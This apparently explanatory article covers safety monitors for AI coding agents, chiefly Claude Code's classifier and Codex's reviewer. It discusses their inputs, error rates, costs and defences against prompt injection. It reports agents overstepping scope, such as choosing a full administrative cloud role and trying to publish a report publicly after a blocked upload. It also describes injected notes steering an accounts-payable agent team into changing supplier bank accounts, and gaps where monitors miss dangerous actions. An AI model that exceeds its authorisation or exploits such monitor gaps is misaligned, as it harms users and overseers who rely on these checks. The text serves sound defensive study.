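Claude Code's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion or that the target was certainly the agent's own. It leaves out tool results because an attacker's instructions usually enter there. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's secrets to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier doesn't need to see the file to catch this, because the user never asked the agent to send secrets to an outside address.

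Anthropic also tested giving the classifier two other selections from the transcript. When the classifier also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any variant, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either variant. Each of the 52 actions is worth almost two percentage points, so the drop in the first test may come from a handful of them. The second result is easier to believe without figures, because a monitor that cannot read the user's request cannot check what the user authorised.

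Because of this selection, the classifier cannot determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned, it may have looked the name up or invented it, and the command is the same in both cases. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to prompt injection.

A monitor can raise a false alarm because it is missing a fact. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's permission modes gives the example of a command that deletes a whole folder but identifies it only by a variable that holds the folder's path. The classifier blocks the command if nothing it can see assigns a path to that variable. The agent can clear the block by repeating the command with the path written out, so this false alarm usually adds one more call.

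The classifier can also fail to block an action because it lacks a relevant fact. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it assumes that a repository is private unless the address, or something else it can read, indicates otherwise. An agent might run a command that reports the repository as public, but the classifier does not receive the command's output. Unless the user says that the repository is public, the classifier may allow an upload of confidential material that it would otherwise have blocked.

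#### Giving some facts back

Anthropic has since restored some of the classifier's context. It now also reads the project's standing instructions to the agent, and operators can write software that attaches notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself first checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. After the testing firm Apollo Research found attacks that got through, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about its environment. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

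The likely difference between this and the earlier test, in which more context made the classifier worse, is who wrote the added text. The agent, or whoever wrote a web page, can use the text to argue for an action, but a harness's report that a folder contains unsaved work leaves little room for argument.

The classifier sees little besides the user's messages, so its decisions depend heavily on them. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier will block uploads to the shared server even where its default rules allow them. But it rereads the conversation at each check, so the prohibition can be lost if Claude Code drops that message when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any prohibition that must always apply.

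Delegation causes a related problem. When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier review the task before the handover, while the user's real request is still visible, and review the second agent's actions again when it reports back.

### What other monitors read

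Codex's reviewer works from a fuller record than Claude Code's classifier does. The table compares the inputs OpenAI lists for the reviewer with those of the classifier. The Claude Code column describes the requests Claude Code itself sends, but for many sessions Anthropic's servers now carry out the review instead.

| Input | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
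| Agent's visible prose | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| Other facts | Project instructions, state of unsaved work, operator's notes | Its own read-only checks, which it seldom makes |

In the branch example, Codex's reviewer could read the list of branches and notice that the tenth belongs to a colleague. Claude Code's classifier would see ten names and have to decide from the user's wording alone. But the same access exposes Codex's reviewer to any instruction planted in a tool result.

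Public evidence does not show which choice loses less work. In prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned, 5.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer on, and none succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without any monitor, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of what each monitor sees.

Google limits what the monitor for its Chrome browser agent can see. The monitor, a model called the Alignment Critic, vetoes any action that does not serve the user's stated goal. It sees only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so a web page cannot influence it directly. This gives the critic less context, but Google points out that approving or rejecting one action is simpler than planning the work.

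Limiting what a monitor sees is a poor choice when the monitor has to detect why a model did something. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass their data through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only a model's actions, which in these tests included its final answer, detected much less than monitors that read its reasoning. In several examples, the model's answer no longer mentioned a hint from the prompt, but its reasoning still connected the hint to the answer.

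That is a different task from deciding whether the user authorised a deletion, where the command itself contains most of the relevant information. Both companies treat the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could make a request that looks harmless to Codex's reviewer, and they rely on other measures, including monitoring of the model's reasoning, to address that risk.

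### Hiding who wrote the answer

An operator can also hide an output's author from the monitor. The monitor is often the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, and may judge its own work leniently. Experiments in 2026 gave different results on how much hiding the author helps, and the effect seems to depend on what else the monitor can see.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed pool of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, the judges showed no general preference for their own selections once the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. With labels, selections marked as the judge's own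 averaged about 4.9 and those marked as another model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges favored the selections labeled as their own.

With ordinary text, hiding the author's name achieves much less. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smallest Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the models' names on 200 of the questions reduced the bias by 0.09 places. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the experiment does not show whose rankings were right.

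The two results are compatible if most of the bias in ordinary text comes from style and shared ideas of what makes a good answer. Chae and colleagues had removed style, so only the label could create a preference. The labels also differed, since "your own selection" directly identifies the work as the judge's own, while a product name does so only if the model can identify which product it is.

A smaller label effect appears even when a human wrote the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave judges identical texts under different filenames and found some bias, though in no clear direction. Removing a name doesn't guarantee anonymity either. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), a model read only a paper's title and abstract and narrowed five possible authors to about two on average. It kept the true author in 61.6% of cases, while random choices of the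 same size would have done so in 39%.

A monitor's rating of an agent's output may depend more on where the output appears in the conversation than on any label saying who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and tool actions. The models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Just telling a model that it had written the action had little effect.

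In the test on code, Khullar and colleagues measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one. It did so 99% of the time when it rated patches in a fresh conversation, 92% when it rated its patch in the turn after writing it, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The models mostly inflated their ratings of faulty patches. In another setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias. The effect was strongest when models judged work they had just produced, so a developer who tests a monitor only on stored examples may overestimate how well it works.

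The operator can fix this with little effort by sending the action to a separate model call that does not present it as the monitor's own earlier turn, as Codex does with its separate reviewer. Using a monitor from another developer should also reduce the preference for familiar style. Ansari and colleagues found that judges from the same model family as the author ranked its answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, so switching to another model from the same family would probably not be enough.

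### The accounts-payable team

Blinding the agent works earlier, by keeping untrusted text out of its context. An operator can also erase an agent's own earlier reasoning after a flag, which is a form of rewriting. Alhindi tested blinding the agent with the simulated accounts department mentioned earlier, a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. An email agent reads the mailbox and passes invoices to an invoice agent, which checks them against the firm's orders and receipts. Two other agents approve and make payments, and a coordinator takes the user's requests, divides the work and maintains the bank's list of payees.

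Each agent on its own satisfies Meta's "Rule of Two", a rule of thumb against prompt injection. It allows an agent at most two of these three properties: reading untrusted input, reaching private data, and changing something or sending data out. The email agent, for example, reads untrusted input but has neither of the other two properties. However, the agents pass text to one another, which can undermine this protection.

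Alhindi therefore wrote a check that treats the team as a graph, with an arrow wherever one agent can pass text to another. The team breaks the rule if both untrusted text and private data can follow the arrows to an agent that can change something or send it out. In this team, four of the five agents fail. Supplier email reaches the invoice agent directly, the coordinator through the invoice agent, and the other two that fail through notes in a shared ledger.

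The team needed only each invoice's number, order number, total and supplier from the emails. Alhindi replaced the email agent with a parser, a small program with no language model, which returns those four fields or reports that the email is not an invoice.

To compare the two versions, Alhindi put three invoices in the mailbox. One came from a supplier's usual address and matched a real order, but it announced a new bank account and included a note telling any AI assistant to update the bank's records before approving the invoice. The user then asked the coordinator to process the mailbox. Each version ran 40 times.

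| Outcome in 40 runs | With the email agent | With the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Planted note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
| A supplier's bank account changed | 7 | 0 |
| Money paid to the attacker | 0 | 0 |

The original team lost no money because it had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. The next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account. In one run, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers.

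The experiment used one team, one malicious email and one old model, GPT-4o-mini, so the 23 and the 7 could be very different with another team, email or model. The zeros are more dependable, since no model in the second version reads the note. The published results cover only the attack, not how many invoices each version processed correctly, so they give no completion ratio.

Some work would be lost, because the parser drops everything outside the four fields, including a supplier's genuine announcement that it has changed banks. Somebody would have to handle that change another way, though many firms would want a person to do it anyway. The parser also avoids running a model on every email, which makes it one of the few safety measures that can reduce the computing bill.

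### A reader with three possible answers

A parser works on documents with a predictable layout, but bug reports and complaints have none, so a program needs a language model to understand them. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software system for running agents, describes a way to use a language model without exposing the main agent to the text.

Their example is an agent that sorts bug reports which anyone can write. The agent calls a small program instead of opening a report itself. The program fetches the page and starts a second model, quarantined like CaMeL's, with no access to the project or the network. The program asks this model one question, such as whether the report describes a new fault in a particular component. It converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and returns only that word to the agent. Any other reply counts as "unclear", as does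 a failure or a timeout.

A planted instruction can still take over the reader, but the reader has nothing to misuse, and the program discards it after the answer. What the page can do to the main agent is limited by the choice of three words. Information theory measures such a choice in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If the three words occur with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the information in one reply is

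H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃) ≤ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

The maximum occurs when all three are equally likely. Ten reports can therefore carry at most 15.8 bits, about as much as two typed characters, however long the pages are. This bound assumes that the main agent gets no information from how long the reader took or how it failed.

The same arithmetic helps in designing a parser's fields. A free-text field for a supplier's name that holds 40 one-byte characters could carry 320 bits, enough for a short instruction. A field limited to a list of 200 known suppliers carries less than 8 bits, too few for an instruction.

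The bound limits how far a page can steer the agent, but the answer may still be wrong. A wrong "yes" wastes a few minutes if it adds a label to a bug report, but it can do harm if it releases a payment. The operator should therefore choose the action each answer triggers as carefully as the answers themselves. The reader also adds a model run for every page, and the operator needs a way to handle "unclear" answers.

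Eisenach and colleagues use a similar bound to keep secrets in. One agent can read a project's private code but has no network access, and another can search the web but sees nothing of the project. The private agent sends the researcher a question padded to exactly k bytes. If S is the private code, E everything the researcher sends out and Z what is already public, then

I(S; E | Z) ≤ 8k bits,

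where I is the information that E reveals about S. A 200-byte question can leak at most 1,600 bits, no matter how many searches follow. Each further question adds to the total, and the bound fails if the agents share files or if the timing of their messages carries information. L3M does not yet enforce such a budget.

### When a few fields are enough

A blinded agent can still do most of its work when the operator can name in advance the few facts each decision depends on, as in matching invoices to orders, sorting reports into known categories or extracting a delivery date. Blinding fails when the agent needs the full text, as it does to summarise a customer's message, answer a complaint or repair a program.

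Coding agents mostly belong to the second group because they have to read the files they change. So Claude Code leaves tool results in the agent's view, but a separate program scans them first and adds a warning when something looks like a planted instruction.

For tasks that need the full text, Alhindi suggests changing the system around the agent that reads it. The operator can take private data or the power to act away from every agent the text can reach, or cut the links that carry the text to those agents. In the accounts team, an extra agent could summarise suppliers' complaints for a human bookkeeper, provided it had no link to the coordinator or the ledger. Rerunning the graph check would show whether the new arrangement is safe.

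Many jobs mix both kinds of task, and an operator can measure the mix before building anything. For example, the operator can collect a few hundred finished tasks with known correct outcomes and use half of them to write the list of fields. The agent then does the other half twice, once with the full text and once with only the fields, and the operator compares how many it completes each way to get a completion ratio. Testing on the tasks used to write the list would inflate the ratio.

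The operator can decide what to do next by checking why tasks failed. Suppose the agent finishes 95 tasks correctly with the full text and 85 with only the fields, a ratio of 0.89. If six of the ten lost tasks needed a due date that was missing from the list, adding that field could raise the ratio to 0.96. If the other four were disputes over damaged goods, no list of fields will be enough, and the operator should send such messages to a person or to a reader without permissions. If most of the failures had been disputes, the job would need the full text.

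The operator can test the monitor's inputs in a similar way, by replaying recorded actions with one input added or removed at a time. False alarms and misses need separate counts, because Anthropic's variant without user messages lowered one rate and raised the other. Denials that users later overrule are especially useful for this test. If the fact that would have prevented the denial was in a tool result, the harness can often look it up and pass it to the monitor as a single value, without the rest of the output. If the fact never changes, such as which storage servers belong to the company, the operator can write it once into the monitor's settings, as Anthropic advises when the monitor keeps blocking the same destination.

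## Running the monitor and paying for it

A monitor needs a threshold, the degree of suspicion at which it blocks an action. In some monitors the threshold is a numerical score, and in others the wording of the instructions sets it. A stricter threshold blocks more of the dangerous actions but also more of the harmless ones. Better information can reduce both errors, but once the operator has chosen a model and its inputs, moving the threshold only reduces misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

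A dangerous call that the monitor misses can destroy a database, while a false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to a single retry, in which the agent reconsiders and finds another way. But harmless calls vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many interruptions.

### A fast filter and a slower second check

Claude Code's classifier works in two stages, and only the second can block a call. The first stage produces a single token, yes to block or no to allow, without reasoning. Its final instruction is to "err on the side of blocking". Calls it allows run immediately. Calls it flags go to the second stage, which reads the same text with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before giving a verdict.

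Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 810 of the first stage's 850 false alarms, but it also cleared about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. A second stage of this kind can add misses but can't remove any, because it reviews only the calls that the first stage flagged.

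In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

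Whether the second stage is worth having depends on the price of each error. Let p be the share of checked calls that are dangerous, L the loss from a miss and R the cost of a false alarm. The second stage removes 8.1 percentage points of false alarms and adds 10.4 points of misses, so leaving aside its computing cost, it pays when

(1 − p) × 0.081 × R > p × 0.104 × L.

If we assume that one checked call in 1,000 is dangerous, the two sides balance when a miss does about 780 times as much damage as a false alarm. If each false alarm wastes a minute, that is 13 hours of damage. Losing a scratch folder would do far less damage than this, and losing a production database far more. When a loss as serious as a production database is possible, an operator might do better to block every call the first stage flags, or to send the flagged calls to a person.

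### How far to trust the error rates

The 17% is 9 misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and even that range assumes the 52 were a random sample of all overeager actions. Anthropic instead collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

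A monitor's answers also vary from run to run. Yang and colleagues recorded Claude Code's verdicts on the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

The 0.4% figure is more certain, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, but it covers only the work of one company's staff and an older classifier. The March version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5. In a later study by Anthropic, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in coding sessions, far more than the human testers did.

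#### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, catches 90.3% of overeager actions, 99.3% of prompt injections and 96.1% of the dangerous cases in the hard part of a benchmark called MonitoringBench. It also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. The other 0.9% is an upper estimate of its false alarm rate on such requests, since users sometimes approve things they should have refused.

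The tests are too different to rank the two products by their miss rates, 9.7% for OpenAI and 17% for Anthropic. Anthropic used overeager actions from real sessions, while OpenAI generated its cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Synthetic cases may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

The figure also depends on which categories are included. The 99.3% covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% with destructive deletions and data tampering included, although OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases were not serious.

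On MonitoringBench, a run counts as caught if the reviewer rejects any of its actions, so recall per run can be much higher than recall per action. For example, a reviewer with an independent 50% chance of rejecting each of five bad actions would catch 97% of such runs.

The false-alarm rates also have different denominators. OpenAI's 0.9% applies only to requests to leave the sandbox, which are a small part of what Codex does.

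#### One benchmark for several monitors

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode on the benchmark of 128 deliberately ambiguous operations tasks described in the first section. Auto mode let through 81% of out-of-scope actions. More than a third of the actions that changed anything never reached the classifier, because they were file edits inside the project. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and raised false alarms on 31.9% of the rest. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the different workload.

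Yang and colleagues later tested three products on the same tasks, and none of the monitors blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. A stricter threshold would help little, because it would block more of both. They then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the task covered, and reran the monitors on the same actions.

| Monitor | Misses, original request → scope stated | False alarms, original request → scope stated |
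|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both error rates fell in all three products, although the fall in Codex's false alarms could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The agents also did better when they repeated the whole tasks with the scope stated. None proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks ending in the right state rose from at most 34% in the original runs to 94% for Claude Code, 99% for Codex and 49% for Qwen Code. The sentences stating the scope came from the benchmark's reference answers, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be.

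Codex rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, and some of its remaining misses came from how it combined the two ratings. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them. An operator who wants a stated limit to be binding has to make the monitor block any action it rates as poorly authorised, whatever the risk rating.

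Using a stronger model as the monitor did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, counted misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the stronger model had refused every one of the 197 second-stage requests, and each refusal counted as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. An operator who counts only misses could therefore mistake a failing monitor for a strict one.

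### What each check costs

Every checked call passes through the first stage, and a share f of them goes on to the second. The average cost per call is therefore

C = c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage once. Suppose the second stage costs 20 times as much as the first because it writes out its reasoning. With c₁ = 1 and Anthropic's 8.5% of harmless calls flagged, a harmless call costs 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 units on average. Sending every call to the second stage would cost 20. The true ratio may be lower than 20, because the second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing of the shared text.

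In this example, the second stage accounts for 63% of the cost, so the operator would save the most by flagging fewer harmless calls. Halving f would reduce the average cost to about 1.9 units.

The second stage can also be a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a filter that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person through a chat service. If the person spent 30 seconds on each request, human review would average three seconds per action, which is a lot for an agent that takes thousands of actions.

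#### A cascade with published costs

The best public figures on monitoring overhead come from a different kind of monitor, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

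*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the system as a cascade. In one version, the first stage cost about a third as much per input as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the formula gives 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the paper reports. Flagging less traffic would save little in such a system, because most of the money goes on the first stage, which runs on everything.

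So the next version replaced the first stage with something almost free. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the sum to a probability of harm:

P(harm) = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. Running a separate monitor of 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or some 20,000 times as many. To keep one odd token from triggering a flag, the system averages the probe's score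 over neighbouring tokens.

The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, a 7.9-fold reduction from the earlier cascade's 1.3 units. The measured reduction was about eightfold.

The final system used 3.5% of the computing of the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new one adds less than 1%. The new system refused 0.05% of queries in a month of production traffic. The paper's own version of the previous generation refused 0.073%, so the new design accounts for only a small part of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%.

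Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which anyone using a closed model through its developer's interface lacks. In these tests, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Combining its score with a separate classifier's worked better than using either alone. These results concern answers in a chat, and a probe trained to recognise weapons advice would need retraining to judge whether a user had authorised a deletion.

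### False alarms over a long task

If each checked call has an independent chance a of a false alarm, a task with n checked calls has at least one with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 checked calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. The average is only 0.8 per task, so a typical long task would have one interruption or none. With the first stage alone, the average would be 17. Claude Code stops relying on the classifier after 20 blocks in a session, and false alarms alone would reach that limit after about 235 checked calls with only the first stage, compared with 5,000 with the full classifier.

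At Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions contain a denial. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per checked call, false alarms alone would produce that share if each session had only 26 checked calls. Many sessions may be short, or the false alarms may cluster in a few of them. One missing fact can cause several false alarms in a row, and after three consecutive blocks Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

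The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the work. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. It refused 4 to 8 of 316 legitimate calls (1.3% to 2.5%). On AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks with planted attacks, Yang and colleagues found false-alarm rates of about 12% for Claude Code, 0.7% for Codex and 13% for Qwen Code. At a rate of 2%, a task with 35 checked calls has about an even chance of at least one false alarm.

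Many of these refusals do not stop the agent from finishing the task. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, the agent finished 92.4% of tasks without auto mode and 89.0% with it, a completion ratio of 0.96. The difference of about three tasks in 97 is small enough to be due to chance.

Auto mode's leniency helps explain the high ratio. Sharma and colleagues also tested each defence on calls that the task did not need, weighted by the harm they could do. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while four other defences allowed between 8% and 13%. One of the four, CaMeL, reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points with the same model. But Progent, which writes a policy for each task and tightens it as the agent works, allowed 10% and lost no tasks when Sonnet 5 wrote its policies. On these office and banking tasks, at least, agents could finish the work without the extra leniency.

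### Delay, and when to check

Checking an action before it runs makes the agent wait for a round trip to a model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions a possible "small impact" on tokens, cost and delay. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 3.2 seconds per command for its own monitor, and 6.4 seconds at the 95th percentile. At the median, 200 checks add about 11 minutes. That would be annoying in a half-hour session with somebody waiting, but it would barely matter in a seven-hour overnight run like one at Nuro. A filter that outputs a single token should be faster, and many calls don't go on to a second stage.

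Checking after the action avoids the wait, but some effects can no longer be undone by then. To be able to undo a command, the monitor built by Wu and colleagues first saves the state of the agent's container, an isolated copy of the workspace, and then runs the command inside it with the network switched off. A separate model reads a short report of the files changed and the connections attempted. If it approves the changes, they stay and the agent receives the output. If it rejects them, the system restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

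Seeing a command's effects matters when its text doesn't reveal them. For example, "make clean" runs whatever the project's build file lists under that name, which could delete temporary files or the source code. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool did hidden damage, and paired each with a harmless version that used the same command.

| Method | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Dangerous tasks finished safely | Harmless twins with a false alarm |
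|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Agent sees the effects afterwards and can undo them | 35.3% | 22.5% | none possible |
| Separate model sees the effects before they become final | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model in this experiment, so its row does not describe the product as Anthropic ships it. The second row covers YoloFS, a file system that never blocks a command. Its agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

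Without the report of effects, the same separate model raised false alarms on 61.8% of the harmless twins and let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. The report reduced both errors by giving the model better evidence, as the scope statements did.

The trial run added only about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, and the whole monitor cost 1.9 cents per task on a second benchmark. Rolling back the trial run can't undo anything outside the container, so a command that sends an email or changes a remote database needs a check before it runs.

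### Who pays, and what the makers promise

Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens. On Enterprise plans, and for developers who pay by the token or go through a cloud provider, separate classifier calls count towards usage. Sessions that Anthropic's servers review make no separate calls. The agent's further attempts after a false alarm still count as ordinary model use, and the user has to wait for them whatever the plan.

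Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. OpenAI says Auto-review is not a deterministic security guarantee, because it checks only requests to cross a boundary and can make mistakes.

### What to log

For every check, the operator should record the exact action, each stage's verdict and rationale, the version of the monitor's model and instructions, the delay, the tokens used and what the agent did next. Yang and colleagues could not explain 10 of the 17 misses that Codex's monitor made in one run with the scope stated, because nobody had saved its full rationales. Timeouts, refusals and unreadable replies need their own category, or an outage will look as if the monitor had briefly become stricter.

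In production, OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves, how much delay it adds, how often users overrule it and which commands it flags most. Some combinations of readings suggest a badly set threshold, and others a fault that no threshold will fix:

| Reading | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The first stage flags well over 10% of calls and the second clears nearly all of them | The first stage is too strict, and the operator is paying for needless second checks |
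| The first stage flags very little and the second upholds most of it | The first stage may be too lenient |
| Users overrule many different kinds of denial | The final threshold is too strict |
| Denials cluster on one server, folder or command | The monitor lacks a fact about the environment |
| The monitor blocks dangerous and harmless test actions at similar rates | The request or the policy does not say what the agent may do |
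| Denials jump although the work has not changed | The monitor is failing, or its model or instructions have changed |

The share of denials that are false alarms is a poor measure of how well a monitor works. Suppose again that one checked call in 1,000 is dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, a monitor checking 10,000 calls would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five denials in six would be mistaken.

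Misses are harder to find because they look like any other approval in the log. In the same example, there would be about two among nearly 10,000 approved calls, and a random audit of 500 approvals would have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding either. It is better to audit the calls that the first stage flagged and the second stage released, which by Anthropic's figures make up only 8% of all calls but contain about 60% of the misses. The first stage never flagged the remaining misses, so this audit would not find them. The operator therefore also needs a fixed set of known dangerous actions to replay, without executing them, whenever the monitor changes. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier against Apollo Research's attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught.

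## Asking again: resampling and retrying

When a monitor blocks an action, the simplest way to continue the task is to ask the model again. The harness can do this without mentioning the block (resampling), or it can tell the agent that its action was blocked (retrying). Claude Code and Codex both retry. Most research on repeated attempts is about resampling, because separate draws from one prompt are easier to analyse. This research mostly uses maths and programming problems with known answers.

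### How each procedure works

To resample an action, the harness keeps a copy of the context from just before the proposed call. Each time the monitor flags a call, the harness samples a new one from that copy, until a call passes or the harness reaches its resampling limit.

The harness can also draw several outputs at once and choose among those that pass. This takes less time than drawing them one at a time but more computing, because every output is generated even when the first would have passed. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses both methods. In its batched version, the harness returns one of the outputs even if none has passed. That makes sense in a maths test where a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, but an operator worried about harm should have the harness return nothing.

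Retrying adds the refusal to the context. In Claude Code, the agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, along with the reason and an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith and look for a safer path instead of a way around the block. Codex also presents a denial differently from an ordinary sandbox error. An agent that meets an ordinary error will usually look for another way to get the same result, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent built to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Codex's message therefore forbids reaching the same outcome indirectly.

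Codex users can also overrule a denial by selecting it from a list of recent denials. This approves one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

In one case from Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the call. With this mismatch given as the reason for the denial, the agent can see what to change, whereas a resample might well produce the same role again. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. After that denial, Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

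### Why a false alarm costs one retry

As calculated earlier, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless checked calls have at least one false alarm. If every flag ended the session, only 45% would finish. With retrying, a flag ends the session only if the agent finds no other way to proceed. If it finds one after nine flags in ten, 92% of the sessions finish.

The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption, because Anthropic doesn't say how often the agent recovers from a false alarm. OpenAI reports four recoveries in seven denials, but some of those denials may have been correct.

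A retry like this takes roughly one more model call and one more check. Resampling takes about the same if the harness redraws a single call. If the monitor checks only the finished product, such as a complete code change, each new draw repeats the whole run.

### The chance of ending with an acceptable output

A short formula shows how much resampling can achieve. Let p be the chance that an output is acceptable, t the chance that an acceptable output passes the monitor, and f the miss rate, which is the chance that an unacceptable output passes. Each try can end in three ways:

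- The output is acceptable and passes, with probability a = tp.
- The output is unacceptable and passes anyway, with probability f(1 − p).
- The monitor flags the output, and the harness draws again.

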